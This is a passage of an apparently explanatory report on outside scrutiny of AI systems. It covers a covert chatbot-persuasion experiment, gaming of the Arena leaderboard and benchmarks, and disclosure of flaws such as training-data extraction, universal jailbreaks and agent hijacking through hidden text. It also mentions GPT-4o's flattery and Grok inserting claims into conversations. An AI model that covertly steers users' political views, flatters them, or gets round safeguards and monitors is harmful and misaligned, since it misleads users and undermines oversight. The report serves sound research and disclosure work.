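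Such experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has started. Outside a study, people may not want long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot, a problem Hackenburg and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck".

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They were partly responding to an episode in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Those claims were easy to notice, and the researchers wanted to know whether a company could influence people more subtly.

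They built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups:

- The covert group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
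- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The open-persuasion group used the same ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs or money. They measured support with three survey questions. They also treated the question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot measure to get a separate estimate in percentage points.

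| Result | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | Just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Change on the imaginary ballot | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. On the five-point scale, the covert effect was about 0.05 points and the open one about 0.49. The covert effect on the scale only just reached statistical significance, and the one-point change on the imaginary ballot could easily be due to chance.

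The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's service. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. People whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it.

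Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. If the instruction affected only the 60% who saw a mention, the average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a whole discussion, even when people see it.

The two effects were also measured at different times. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before people had time to forget the arguments. In a separate trial, they told people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 40% smaller. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded at the same rate, it would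 still be several times that of the covert one.

The social media trial also makes the main result less reassuring, because a slanted chatbot did influence people who were already discussing the subject. Velez and colleagues have good evidence that it is hard to steer users towards a topic they never raise, but voters raise some topics themselves. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Those voters may have few other sources to check the answer against.

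A small average effect could also matter if enough people used the same chatbot. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. If 40% of voters used one slanted chatbot and it moved them by one point, the average across all voters would move by 0.4 points, enough to decide only a very close vote. This calculation relies on a result about an unfamiliar policy, and views of well-known candidates may be harder to change.

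### What developers can change

When a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, its developer can connect the product to a maintained source and check the answer again. When it repeats a fabricated poll, the developer can exclude the pollster. Both fixes can be made without retraining the model, but they do not automatically apply to other companies' products that use the same model through an API.

Persuasive skill is hard to separate from what makes a model useful. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade because they offer facts or factual claims and are "just good clear explainers". The Carnegie Endowment describes a project that tested nineteen models on more than 700 political issues and found that their persuasiveness came largely from making many factual claims. A developer that trained a model to explain things less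 clearly would also make it worse at teaching or giving medical information.

The same project found that further training and prompting could make models significantly more persuasive but also less accurate. Developers can therefore avoid rewarding persuasion for its own sake. If they don't, accuracy audits might catch some of the resulting errors, but a chatbot can also mislead people by choosing only the true facts that favour one side.

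Developers can also restrict how people use a model's ability to persuade. OpenAI bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for large-scale campaign messages. It says it designs ChatGPT not to manipulate users or conceal relevant viewpoints, and it tests its models for political bias. These measures don't make the model less persuasive, and OpenAI doesn't attribute any of them to Hackenburg and colleagues or other persuasion research. Velez and colleagues' study appeared on 25 November, after the election, which left developers little time to respond. Its conclusion is also addressed as much to regulators as to developers: a company that wanted to change many minds would have to argue openly, which regulators and users could more easily notice.

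## Chatbot Arena and benchmarks that developers aim for

Developers can check their score on a public benchmark as often as they like and try to raise it, so outside judgement can influence development much faster through a benchmark than through a study like the one on covert persuasion. But a developer can sometimes raise the score without making the model much better.

### How votes become ratings

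The best-known ranking of chatbots began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes how it works. A visitor to the website types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. Because visitors ask whatever they like, there is no fixed list of questions for models to memorise.

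Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that often face strong opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating, R, and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead should win 76%. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. It can then compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if a single scale describes quality reasonably well, which is doubtful when one model is better at poetry and another at code.

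### Choosing the best of 27 variants

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, one of which had an entry on Arena. Voters there were judging a version customised to appeal to them, not the one people could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 including Arena's separate vision leaderboard, and that Google had tested ten. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified who owned the anonymous models mainly by asking the models. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on Arena.

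Private testing matters because developers saw all their variants' scores, but only released models appeared on the leaderboard. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has an independent random error, each variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one does so is about 46%. On average, the highest score is about two standard errors above the variants' true score.

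| Equally good variants | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 10. Even so, a developer allowed to choose which score to publish would choose 1,069.

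The argument was mostly about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which agrees with the last row of the table, and added that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Arena's operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that the researchers had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily.

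Arena has the stronger argument about luck, but new votes won't remove the advantage of a variant that really is better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators consider it good if testing helps developers match people's preferences. Whether it is depends on what people prefer, and GPT-4o's flattery showed that users' approval can be a poor training signal.

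### Who gets the data

Developers also receive data on what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena objected that the share for open models was 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Including them raises the estimate for open models to 38.6%.

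To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
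|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena replied that this shows nothing about Arena itself, because GPT-4o judged the answers instead of people. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but that match could weaken once a developer trains for it. Their result is still good evidence that training on Arena's data makes a model better at answering Arena's kind of question. Some of the gain may be useful skill that a multiple-choice test like MMLU would miss, and some may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

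### What Arena changed

Arena disputed much of the paper but acted on some of its recommendations. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) began marking a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ratings, because their scores are still based on the questions people used to ask.

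Arena then made further changes, most of them recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it started giving less weight to votes on models that appear often. From September it marked the score of every model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary", however few variants the developer had tried. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wanted a score before launch had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model, so a repeat of the Llama 4 episode would now break an explicit rule. In May 2026 Arena corrected for a newly observed bias towards the answer on the left in one type of vote.

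Arena hasn't adopted the two strongest proposals, which were to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and see the results privately. Arena also gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models.

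### What a rising exam score can mean

Most benchmarks have fixed questions with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions, written by experts in dozens of subjects. A program can grade the answers, and a quick internet search won't reveal them. The best model scored 8% when the exam appeared in early 2025. A year later the top score was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about a different reasoning test. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

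These scores aren't fully comparable. Fable 5.2 could use tools, and the first score was low partly because the exam's makers had tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure they were difficult.

Much of the rise probably reflects greater skill, but contamination and targeted training could also contribute. Contamination occurs when test questions and answers get into a model's training data. This could happen by accident because the exam's questions are public, and a model with web search might also find the answers during the test. In targeted training, a developer trains the model on many similar questions. The model may learn a good deal of real science that way, but its score will overstate how well it does on problems that don't look like exam questions.

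Hidden questions, like SecureBio's private tasks, help detect contamination. They are less useful against targeted training, which should raise scores on public and hidden questions alike. Hidden questions can also leak, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API has to send them to the developer's servers.

Refined versions address a different problem, faulty questions, which limit how high a model can score without having seen the answers. This limit matters more as models approach the top of the scale. The exam's makers have issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent tests. Refinement makes faulty questions a less likely explanation for high scores, but it doesn't protect against memorisation if the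 original questions were already public.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, shows how ownership can complicate a benchmark. Earlier models had scored below 2%, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this (Fortune, 2025).

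Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50 problems, whose solutions Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

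In a LessWrong reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept to the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check. A developer can also benefit from the solutions without training on them, for example by scoring several checkpoints and releasing the best, much as Meta could on Arena. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

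Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The jump in mathematical ability was therefore probably real, though the later result can't show how much of o3's original score might be due to OpenAI's access to the benchmark.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, tests how reliably models do easy things, whereas expert exams measure the hardest things they can do. The researchers wrote questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people solved it without tools. They then wrote close variants, which gave 136 families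 of four questions, or 544 in total.

The researchers asked each question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
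| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Small error rates add up quickly over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because it fails mostly on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Part of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall comes from refusals, and counting those as correct would raise its result from 63.0% to 67.4%.

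The researchers deliberately chose questions that models had failed, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Choosing the best of many variants makes models look better, and choosing questions this way has the opposite effect. The question selection affects new models less, and 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

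The exam also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores across the whole exam. The researchers attributed all these misses to human error. They never asked people to answer the variants or repeat a question, so nobody knows how people would do on all 16.

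Google keeps 432 of the questions private while its own models compete, which gives it an advantage similar to OpenAI's with FrontierMath. A Gemini model also graded the answers. OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is little sign of favouritism so far, but outsiders will find it harder to trust a future Gemini model's score.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions included an image. But models also did worst on visual questions and best on mathematics and following rules, while people did the opposite. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, and many answers were off by only one. A separate test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), found a much larger gap between people and models on visual tasks such as counting regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best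 of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

Longer reasoning reduced these errors much less than others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for getting all 16 right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. To raise visual scores, developers will probably have to improve how models perceive images.

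## Flaws reported by researchers whom no company invited

Most people who find faults in a language model have no contract with its developer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities describe how they made ChatGPT output text it had memorised from its training data. They report recovering more than ten thousand passages for about $200 in queries. Some passages contained real people's contact details. To check that ChatGPT hadn't invented the text, the researchers searched about nine terabytes of web data for exact matches.

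According to the team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly on 11 July and realised on 31 July that it was reproducing training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November.

404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw. When the reporters tried the attack, ChatGPT refused, and it now flagged such requests as violations of its terms of service.

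The researchers cautioned that a patch like this blocks an exploit (one way of attacking a system) without fixing the vulnerability (the weakness that makes the attack possible). ChatGPT had still memorised the text, and someone might find another way to extract it. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supports this warning by describing two attacks that recover training data.

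### How coordinated disclosure works

The 90-day wait comes from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure that software security has developed over three decades. It usually goes like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms the flaw and judges how urgent it is, a step called triage.
3. If other companies' products have the same flaw, the researcher or a neutral coordinator tells them too.
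4. Everyone keeps the details secret for a limited period while the companies prepare a fix.
5. The researcher and the companies publish, often with a public identification number (a CVE) that lets customers check whether the flaw affects them.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated flaw reports since 1988. A time limit on keeping a flaw secret gives the company a reason to act. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up companies' fixes.

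This procedure suits language models less well. Ordinary software usually either has a flaw or doesn't, but a model may misbehave in only some of its replies. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some serious flaws. If 1,000 agents read a web page that hijacked 5% of them, the attacker would control 50. Establishing a rate also takes many trials, as with AISI's cyber ranges.

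It can even be hard to tell whether a reported flaw exists. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting that ChatGPT had exposed other users' private data. Uzonyi says the people assessing the report struggled to tell whether the data was real or ChatGPT had made it up.

The same flaw may also affect many models. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, and a technique that works on one company's model will often work on another's. The person who finds it may need to tell a dozen organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms could take a day or more. Developers have little incentive to pass reports to competitors, though several have agreed to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum.

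A flaw in a language model may have no complete fix. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but nobody can point to a line that makes a model memorise text or accept a jailbreak. The developer can filter the known attack or retrain the model, but neither guarantees that a variation of the attack will fail. Because most leading models run on the developer's own servers, outsiders may not know which version they are using, so a failed attempt to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove that the developer has fixed it.

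### Legal risk and safe harbour

Developers' terms of service generally forbid people to seek harmful output, which researchers have to do to test a safeguard. The developer may close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is unclear whether it covers research that may have nothing to do with security, such as studies of a chatbot's biases.

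In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked major developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal reprisal, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Some developers already had access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because they were underfunded, included too few kinds of people and weren't independent of the company.

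A developer could object that a researcher and an attacker may type the same request, so it can't safely exempt either from its rules. A workable safe harbour therefore has to depend on what people do with their findings. For example, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other firms, excludes research done for extortion from its *Safe Harbor* policy. But the developer may have to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the person intends.

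In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers whom third parties sue. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a flaw in several developers' models would need each developer to adopt it to be protected. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the new terms.

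### What bug bounties accept

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. It gives them permission to look and a place to send what they find, but it decides which flaws qualify. OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. The bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. GPT-4o's flattery would have been hard to report under that rule, because its remedy involved changing how OpenAI trained the model.

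Separate programmes accept some jailbreaks:

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can take part | Whether researchers can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology campaigns | Jailbreaks for biological risks | Accepted applicants, when a campaign is open | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks of its filters | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
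| Anthropic's cyber programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, once they agree the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and Anthropic grades submissions at its sole discretion. The cyber programme pays nothing, but researchers can report the same jailbreak to other developers, so it is closer to traditional coordinated disclosure than the paid bounty is.

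Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, attribute this openness to outside pressure. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government had cut off access to it because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle such reports. They also say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that these problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Researchers can use these buttons to flag a bad reply, but not to explain the technique that produced it.

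Companies also have an incentive to play down reports, since a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Anthropic has drafted a public severity scale that could make this harder. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic can raise the grade but can't lower it, though it still assigns the scores that determine the initial grade.

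### FLARE-AI's single report

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, to let people write one report and send it to everyone concerned. They released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026. Beforehand, they had compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that tracks threats to AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

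FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the website stops the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow.

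A report has only six required fields, including the system involved, a description of the flaw and its effects. Optional questions, which can bring the total to about 30, cover how to reproduce the flaw, what evidence the reporter has and whether the reporter plans to publish. Developers told the designers that they also needed to know the exact version of the system and whether the reporter had used an app or an API. Most existing forms don't ask for these details separately.

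The form has separate questions about the severity of the harm to individuals and to society. During its design, academics had pointed out that sycophancy, for instance, may look minor in one conversation but do serious harm across many.

The website then produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests where to send it, such as to developers, government agencies, public databases of AI incidents or CERT/CC. The reporter decides where to send the file, or can download it without sending it to anyone. At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review the reports they receive and, if warranted, contact every affected company.

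The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of whom worked for AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms, questions with no "unknown" option and file uploads with nowhere to describe the file, all of which the designers fixed. The tests didn't measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

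### Arguments for and against open reporting

An open channel reaches far more people than a developer could hire or invite. They can respond as soon as a problem appears, whereas invited evaluators often have a few weeks before release. Uninvited researchers can also investigate subjects the developer would rather they left alone.

The 2023 case only partly supports the argument about numbers. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, and several other researchers noticed the same odd behaviour in early August, but they didn't realise that the text was training data. It took specialists with a huge collection of web text to work that out. An open channel would therefore be most useful if it accepted reports from people who can't fully explain what they have seen, and had experts who could explain it.

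But such reports take a lot of work to check. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warns of a flood of reports, many of them minor. Conventional software already has this problem. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

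FLARE-AI's standard format should make each report quicker to sort, but easier reporting could also increase the total workload. Someone who sends a report to twelve companies fills in one form instead of twelve, but twelve teams still have to check the same claim. A coordinator could check it once for all of them, which is a good argument for routing reports through CERT/CC or a similar body. Chowdhury also says that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill in Congress that would have NIST, the US standards agency, set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database.

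The most serious objection is that a report may itself be dangerous. Evidence that a model will explain how to build a chemical weapon might include the explanation, and a database of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by keeping no central store of reports, but each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful outputs and full prompts confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This seems better than permanent silence, which mainly protects the company's reputation once it has fixed the flaw. Strict secrecy agreements may also lead researchers who refuse to sign them to post their jailbreaks on social media.

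### Whether reports have changed models

Public records show that uninvited reports have led to changes in AI products, but rarely show a change to the model itself. After Nasr and colleagues' report, the visible change was that ChatGPT refused a particular kind of request. A filter could have caused those refusals without any change to the model.

Uzonyi's report has a clearer record. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bounties, lists it as accepted and fixed, with the highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward. But Uzonyi describes the fault as a failure to keep different customers' information apart, which is a problem with the product around the model. Knight gives another example, in which the security company LayerX found a way to make AI web browsers ignore their safeguards. LayerX says the browsers' makers have fixed the flaw.

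Confidential bounties may well have led to changes in training that outsiders never hear about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how many jailbreaks researchers find in each model and how long developers take to fix them. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and reports that even these developers sometimes dispute how serious a flaw is and don't guarantee that they will act on it.

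Researchers without such contacts may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. If the jailbreak later stopped working, Barton-Cooper could not tell whether the email was the reason.

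## How often companies document a response to outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found no adequate public response from companies to 86% of the significant risks that evaluators had reported. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler reviewed more than three years of published evaluations and looked for the companies' responses. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published the study on 18 November 2026.

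### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from these reports, then narrowed them down.

| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
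| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Findings with a documented company response | 25 |

A finding counted as adverse if it was an empirical result that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks, so companies can't easily object that the researchers applied an outside standard. But these frameworks mostly cover severe dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. They are a poor guide to problems like flattery or wrong voting deadlines, which may affect far more people.

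The frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were too loose for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Anyone who uses such documents to decide what counts as a hazard has to rely partly on judgement. The Belfer Center researchers did set their criteria for significant risk in advance, so they couldn't adjust the threshold after seeing how companies had responded.

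A response counted only if the company made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The change had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. Of the 179 findings, 25 (14%) received a response that met all these criteria.

The other 154 include more than silence, because under this definition a vague promise or an inadequate remedy also counts as no response. Proportionality is probably the hardest part to judge, but modest errors wouldn't change the overall result. If the researchers had wrongly rejected 15 responses, correcting that would raise the share with a documented response from 14% to only 22%.

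Requiring explicit credit probably excludes some real repairs. ChatGPT began refusing the requests that Nasr and colleagues had used to extract its training data, but it was journalists who reported the patch. Anthropic fixed the fault behind most of Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4, but said its own staff had already seen much of the same behaviour. Neither repair would clearly count as a documented response. SecureBio's finding of missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra came too late for the study.

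The researchers also looked for responses from policymakers. They found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

### Repairs that OpenAI credits to outsiders

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the kind of response the researchers were looking for. In July 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden text tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged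 in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

From May to August 2025, AISI looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The teams met about once a week. AISI would attack the system, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

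AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its filters further. It also tested its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

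NIST, which includes CAISI, later noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete security improvements resulting from CAISI's work. This is some support from the evaluators' side, though NIST refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

OpenAI's account is unusually specific about causes, but it doesn't match each of AISI's reports to a fix, so it would be hard to count as a dozen separate responses. AISI also sent its reports privately. A study that starts from published findings can miss faults that evaluators reported privately and neither side published, whether developers fixed or ignored them.

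Some of the most damaging findings may also never be published. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn about exit clauses, which let a developer withhold an adverse report and disclose only that a review took place. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he fears that a critical one would lose him future work. Nobody knows whether including any unpublished findings would raise or lower the 14%.

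### Silence and inaction

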